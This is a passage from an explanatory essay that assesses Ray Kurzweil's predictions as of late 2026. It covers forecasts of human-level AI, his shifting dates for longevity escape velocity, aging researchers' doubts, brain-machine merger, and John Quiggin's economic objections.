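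A likely reason is how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and poorly when success is vague or takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check. It did not find the same speed-up on a fourth measure, in which models had no outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

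Kurzweil's forecast therefore depends largely on whether progress spreads from checkable tasks to those that are harder to check. Newsroom America reported that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent skeptic of rapid change, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's move toward more creative tests and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

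### When forecasters expect human-level AI

If the boldest forecast of late 2026 is right, Kurzweil's date is too late. It comes from the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would do more than Kurzweil's forecast requires, up to two years earlier.

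The group changed its mind mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that happening by November below 4 percent, even in their most aggressive model.

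They then extended several trends to predict when a superhuman researcher would arrive. The trend in employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028, and the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027. The group's full model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure.

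Most of these results rest on the same recent burst of progress at one company, so they are less independent than they look. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end much of the case for 2027 disappears. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative so that competitors would not see it. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

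Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that forecasts like these rely on benchmarks, which are tidier than real work. He compared such forecasts with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100 for both.

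A gap of 33 times is only about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, the length of task AI can handle in real work would reach today's benchmark estimates in about twenty months, around August 2028. Naam's other finding is a more serious problem for the early dates. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the gap will widen, and good benchmark scores in 2029 will not show that AI can do people's jobs.

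Other forecasts fall on both sides of Kurzweil's date. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that artificial general intelligence (human-level AI) was two to three years away, or between late 2028 and late 2029. The same month, the economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), adding the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", a joke about forecasts that never get any closer.

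The head of an AI company has reasons to sound optimistic, and Quiggin's remark is not a worked-out estimate. Still, the range of opinion has moved a long way toward Kurzweil's view. In 2011 Allen and Greaves doubted that the necessary software would exist by 2045. By late 2026, Kurzweil's date of 2029 was near the middle of the range, and some well-informed people thought it too cautious.

### Whether Kurzweil's reasoning held up

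Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI to come from studying the brain, and he argued the same in support of his bet with Kapor.

Large language models, the systems that now come closest to his forecast, have a different origin. Jones and Bergen describe them as networks that learn to produce language from statistical patterns in text and from feedback. Their developers did not need a working model of the cerebellum or any other brain region. The networks consist of many simple connected units loosely modeled on neurons, but that idea is decades older than the scanning trends on which Kurzweil based his schedule.

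Kurzweil predicted that brain research would produce the software for artificial intelligence by the mid-2020s. Progress came by a different route, which helped his 2029 date because it avoided the "complexity brake" that Allen and Greaves had described. If the date proves correct, however, he will deserve less credit than if brain research had produced the software. Vinge's forecast of greater-than-human intelligence by 2030 at the latest did not depend on any one route.

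The different route also explains why the Turing test has become a poor guide to human-level ability. One might expect a machine that worked like a brain to have roughly a person's mix of abilities, so conversing like a person would be good evidence of its other abilities. Language models learned conversation early, then became very good at problems with checkable answers, and still lag in judgment. Kurzweil could therefore win his bet in 2029 with a machine that is not human-level by his own definition.

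Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain by 2020. Even if that had come true on time, human-level work by AI would still not be cheap. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in late 2026, and Udinmwen reported bills of up to $23,000 a day. AI able to do about half of a researcher's shorter tasks therefore cost far more to run than Kurzweil's $1,000 machine would suggest. These are prices for a service, often with many agents working at once, so they do not measure how many calculations per second $1,000 buys.

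## Life extension and the 2045 date since 2008

Kurzweil's diet and pills only had to keep him alive until medicine could take over. He and others use the term "longevity escape velocity" for the point at which medicine adds at least a year of remaining life for each year that passes. Kurzweil has given several dates for it since 2006, and the first three have passed.

### How the date moved

According to the radio show Coast to Coast AM (2005), Kurzweil suggested that the expected human life span would probably exceed 100 years by 2019 and reach about 120 by 2029. The 2019 forecast was wrong, since no country had a life expectancy near 100 that year.

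In July 2006, Kurzweil wrote in Scientific American's *Reprogramming Biology* that he expected to see escape velocity, when progress adds more than a year annually to remaining life expectancy, "within 15 years". At the World Science Festival in June 2008, he told his audience to hang on for another 15 years, according to *The future is now?*. He repeated the 15-year estimate to Kushner in Rolling Stone's *When Humans & Machines Merge* (2009) and in a 2013 interview summarized in The Week's *The forever man*. By 2016, when Business Insider quoted him, his date was around 2029. In June 2024, he said in Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* that it would come between 2029 and 2035. Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever?* (2026) gives the most recent date, 2032.

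| When Kurzweil spoke | Time he allowed | Year implied | His age in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | 15 years | 2021 | 73 |
| June 2008 | 15 years | 2023 | 75 |
| March 2009 | 15 years | 2024 | 76 |
| 2013 | 15 years | 2028 | 80 |
| 2016 | about 13 years | about 2029 | 81 |
| June 2024 | 5 to 11 years | 2029–2035 | 81–87 |
| June 2026 | about 6 years | 2032 | 84 |

Between 2006 and 2013, Kurzweil's target date for life extension moved a year later with each year that passed. Since then it has moved only four years in thirteen, so the wait has shortened from fifteen years to six. In 2024 he put the gain in life expectancy at only four months a year, which means that the first three dates were wrong by his own figures.

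He has also narrowed the claim, which in 2008 applied to anyone who could survive another 15 years. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how*, an extract from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) says that "the most diligent and informed people" will reach escape velocity by around 2030. On the podcast StarTalk, he said 2029 for people who are in touch with the technology. This version is harder to check because national statistics don't identify these groups.

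Kurzweil has also given later dates for the second and third bridges. In 2006 he expected biotechnology, the second, to mature between 2016 and 2021. In a radio interview quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Kurzweil's Vision of Accelerating Longevity* (2008), he said it would take 10 to 15 years, or until 2018 to 2023. In 2006 he expected nanotechnology, the third, in about twenty years, or around 2026. In his 2024 book, he predicts medical nanorobots in the 2030s and expects them to overcome most disease and aging by the end of that decade.

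### What four months a year means

Kurzweil reasons that each year a person lives uses up one year of remaining life, but medical progress during that year gives some of it back. He told Science Friday that in 2024 it gave back about four months. If that rate never changed, a man with twenty years left would live another thirty, because he would use up a net eight months each year. If progress gave back twelve months a year, his remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking.

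By June 2026 Kurzweil put the gain at five months, according to Business Today. If it keeps growing at the rate implied by this and the earlier figure of four months, it will reach twelve months in about 2034. That fits his range of dates, but he was speaking in round numbers, and a one-month difference is too small to establish a trend.

Official statistics offer a partial check. Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years a newborn would live if current death rates never changed. In the United States it was about 78 years in 2008 and 79 in 2024, a gain of roughly three weeks per year. But this measure includes deaths at every age, so drug overdoses among young adults can lower it even while death rates among older people fall. In a Playboy interview that Business Insider quoted, Kurzweil said he meant remaining life expectancy, the average number of years left to people who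 have already reached a given age.

24 Канал's *Учений прогнозує значне подовження тривалості життя людини* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites US Social Security Administration figures on men's life expectancy. A man of 60 has 21.79 years left on average, and a man of 61 has 21.04. The drop is nine months instead of a full year because the second figure excludes men who died at 60. To keep a 60-year-old's remaining years from falling as he ages, medicine would have to raise the official figures by about nine months every year. Gains that large across the population would soon appear in the yearly tables.

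Reaching escape velocity would also protect an old man less than the term suggests. Kurzweil explains in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), a Croatian reprint of a Popular Mechanics article, that the chance of dying would stop rising from year to year. He will be 84 in 2032. If medicine froze his risk at, say, 9 percent a year from then on, he would have about a three in ten chance of living to 2045. He needs progress to continue well past escape velocity, and he expects it to.

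### Why researchers on aging are doubtful

In November 2026, S. Jay Olshansky, an emeritus professor of epidemiology at the University of Illinois Chicago, dismissed escape velocity as voodoo demography. 24 Канал reported that he and his colleagues had studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries whose people live longest. In Hong Kong and the eight countries, life expectancy at birth rose by an average of 6.5 years over that period, or less than three months a year. Kurzweil's forecast depends on these gains speeding up, but they mostly slowed over time.

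Gains in life expectancy have slowed because most people in rich countries now die old. Much of the twentieth century's gain came from preventing deaths among children and young adults, who then had decades to live. Older people often have several diseases developing at once, so a patient who survives one may soon die of another. Each extra year of life expectancy therefore requires a larger cut in death rates than the one before.

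Kurzweil accepts much of this. In Freethink's *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, another extract from his 2024 book, he writes that medicine has already picked most of the "low-hanging fruit". Olshansky's team thought radical life extension unlikely this century unless scientists substantially slow biological aging, and Olshansky supports research into doing so. Kurzweil and Olshansky disagree about how soon such treatments will exist and how anyone will know that they work.

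The evidence for life extension is thin so far. Ynetnews reported in July 2026 that researchers were trying to restore damaged cells by partly reprogramming them, and were testing drugs against mechanisms linked to aging. Most of this work was still in cells, animals or small preliminary human studies, and much of it targeted particular diseases.

Olshansky argues that researchers must count deaths from all causes and compare treated people with similar untreated people. A treatment that promises twenty extra years can be confirmed only after people have lived them, so even treatments that appeared by 2029 might need decades of confirmation. Kevin Kelly made the more general point that experiments on living things take time.

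Kurzweil's answer is to simulate biology on computers. In the 2024 extract he predicts that by the end of the 2020s, simulations will produce some key data on safety and effectiveness in hours instead of years. Simulated trials could include far more patients than real ones, with many combinations of illnesses. He concedes that a flawed model might make a dangerous drug appear safe and that regulators will resist, but he thinks the technology will prevail.

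Kurzweil's examples are better evidence that AI can speed up discovery than that it can speed up testing. He told Science Friday that Moderna had picked its COVID-19 vaccine from several billion possibilities in two days, using simulated trials. Moderna still spent much of 2020 testing the vaccine on people. He also cited AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins when people had worked out only about 170,000. These predictions should help chemists find drugs, but researchers can't tell from a protein's shape what a drug will do to an old person over twenty years. They would need to check a simulator against long-term results from real patients before trusting it on that question, and those results don't exist yet for new kinds of treatment.

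Simulation could still save a lot of time by eliminating bad candidates early. It could also help with treatments for people already near death, because a real benefit would show up within a few years. It is least convincing for treatments that healthy middle-aged people would take for decades.

### Kurzweil at 78

Kurzweil turned 78 in February 2026. His pill count seems to have fallen from the 250 supplements a day in *Fantastic Voyage*. Kushner reported 150 in 2009, and The Week reported more than 150 in 2013, along with constant blood tests. His current intake is less clear because coverage of his 2032 forecast has focused on AI. His advice has not changed. Business Today summarized it as staying healthy through the coming decade to benefit from the treatments that follow.

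In 2009 Kurzweil told Kushner that at 75 he expected to be biologically 40. He turned 75 in 2023, but the prediction is hard to assess without an agreed test of biological age. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, had made a cruder check of a similar claim in *Hope Springs Eternal*, published in Scientific American in 2005. Kurzweil, then 56, said his program had lowered his biological age to about 40, but Shermer guessed from his author photograph that he was 56.

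Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute followed about 390,000 healthy American adults for around twenty years. They reported in 2024 that people who took a multivitamin every day were no less likely to die during that time than people who took none. The result makes it less likely that taking more vitamins adds many years to a healthy person's life. It does not prove that Kurzweil's pills are useless, because the study was not a randomized trial and his personal mixture is very different from a multivitamin.

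Kurzweil's survival is not evidence for or against his pills. According to Social Security figures, the average man of 60 lives to nearly 82, so many men who were 60 in 2008 would be alive now without any special program. Kurzweil had a worse family history than most, but he also had money, good doctors, a careful diet and daily exercise. Any of these might have helped him, as might treatment that controlled his diabetes. Nobody can observe how he would have done without the pills, and he kept changing what he took. Even if he lived to 100, he might have done so anyway. An early death would be equally uninformative, since a treatment that helps people on average can fail in one case.

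### The merger with machines

Kurzweil has kept 2045 as his date for the singularity. When Kushner asked him in 2009 whether he could be wrong, Kurzweil said it might take a few years longer, but he could not imagine being far off. In 2024 he told Science Friday that he was "sticking with that prediction". He said people would connect their brains wirelessly to computers in the cloud, and the extra thoughts would feel like their own.

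The size of the predicted change has varied more than the date. Kurzweil once predicted a billionfold gain in intelligence, but in the interview Orf quotes, he predicts a millionfold gain. On his usual assumption of one doubling a year, the difference is ten years of progress.

The 2045 date also looks early given Kurzweil's figures for computing power. In 2024 he said a dollar bought 135 billion calculations per second, so $1,000 bought about 1.35 × 10¹⁴. In 2005 he had expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ by 2020, more than seventy times as much. His original threshold for the singularity was 10²⁶ for $1,000, which is another 39 doublings away. At one doubling a year, that would take until about 2063.

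In the same 2024 interview, he put human ability at about a trillion calculations per second, one ten-thousandth of his 2005 figure for a brain, without explaining the change. That would lower the threshold to 10²² and bring the date forward to about 2050. Both dates require faster progress than his own chart shows, which is an average of one doubling about every eighteen months since 1939. His original calculation no longer gives 2045, though better software could make up for some of the missing hardware.

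The nanobots have only distant precursors. Kurzweil argued in *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion* (2006) that blood-cell-sized devices were already at work in animals, because a scientist had used them to cure type 1 diabetes in rats. The devices had 7-nanometer pores that let insulin out and kept antibodies from getting in. Such capsules are useful medicine, but they cannot travel to a chosen part of the brain, read signals from neurons, or send them to a computer.

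Brain implants are closer to what he described. His 2006 essay mentioned an approved implant for Parkinson's disease that could receive software updates from outside the body, and since then surgeons have given some paralyzed people electrodes that let them control a computer by thought. These devices show that a direct link between brain and machine is possible, but they still require surgery and connect to a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons. They restore lost abilities, which falls far short of multiplying intelligence. Kurzweil now advises Subsense, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces.

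Kurzweil sometimes describes the merger with AI in a way that needs no implants. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says people have already put language and purpose into a machine, and calls this "a way of us expanding who we are." If using AI counts as merging with it, the merger is well under way and the forecast can hardly fail. His earlier forecast of machines inside the brain by about 2030 was much more definite.

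The merger might also defeat Kurzweil's aim of staying alive, which is a serious objection to it. He now adds a fourth bridge, in which people back up their minds as computer files by the mid-2040s. He calls it a philosophical question whether a restored file would be the same person. Fortune also quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that after too many enhancements the person who remains may be somebody else, so people could end their own lives without knowing it.

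### Superhuman AI without a merger

AI could far exceed human ability long before 2045 while people's brains stay as they are. Developers can improve software, copy it and run it on new chips within months. Putting devices into healthy brains requires years of engineering, human trials and approval, and then people who want the procedure. If the forecasters who expect AI to beat top experts before 2028 are right, even a very fast brain implant program would start far behind. Superhuman AI might then help design the implants, but they would still have to be proven safe in people.

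Such a future would fit Vinge's idea of the singularity better than Kurzweil's, and people now mostly argue about Vinge's. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about AI that makes itself smarter at an increasing rate. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity". Experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed, saying AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter, and neither side's case depends on nanobots or brain implants.

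### Quiggin's economic doubts

John Quiggin's review of Kurzweil's book gives a reason to doubt that either kind of singularity is close. He republished the review in October 2026 because he thought it already contained the analysis needed in current debates about AI and growth.

In *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)* (2005), Quiggin first argued that fast progress in computing had not spread to other technologies. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from America by sea, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited. He also wrote that nothing from recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the contraceptive pill, and that atomic-scale nanotechnology had produced a lot of hype and little else. He took only Kurzweil's appeal to Moore's law seriously.

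He then asked what a thousandfold increase in computing power would do to the economy. Computers might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth would then fade. Or digital technology might take over more and more of what people produce and speed it up. This had happened in communications, where he estimated that productivity growth jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990.

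The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, which here measures how strongly people respond to cheaper computing. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, they spend 50 percent more on computing, and it becomes a larger part of the economy. If they buy only 50 percent more, spending falls by a quarter. Steady growth of the familiar kind continues only if the fall in price and the rise in purchases roughly cancel, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge.

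He suggested that they might cancel if many problems resemble weather forecasting, where each further improvement of the same size requires many times more computing power. A reader pointed out that he had used the wrong mathematical term for such problems, and he agreed to correct it. The error does not affect the economic argument, which holds only if a great many problems are that hard.

US growth since then has been closer to Quiggin's expectations than to Kurzweil's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* found no obvious acceleration between 2002 and 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, as the housing bubble began, and in 2021, during the pandemic recovery. These figures end before AI agents could do much of a researcher's work, so they cannot rule out an acceleration now.

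Quiggin is less certain than his joke about fusion power suggests. In 2005 he thought even a small chance of very rapid growth was worth planning for. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin 2026), published in late November, he writes that superintelligent agents, if they became real, would grow fast enough to take over the economy. The alternative is that AI transforms a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, but leaves others largely unaffected, and investors lose most of the money they have put into data centers. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible at present, but says no one can tell for sure.
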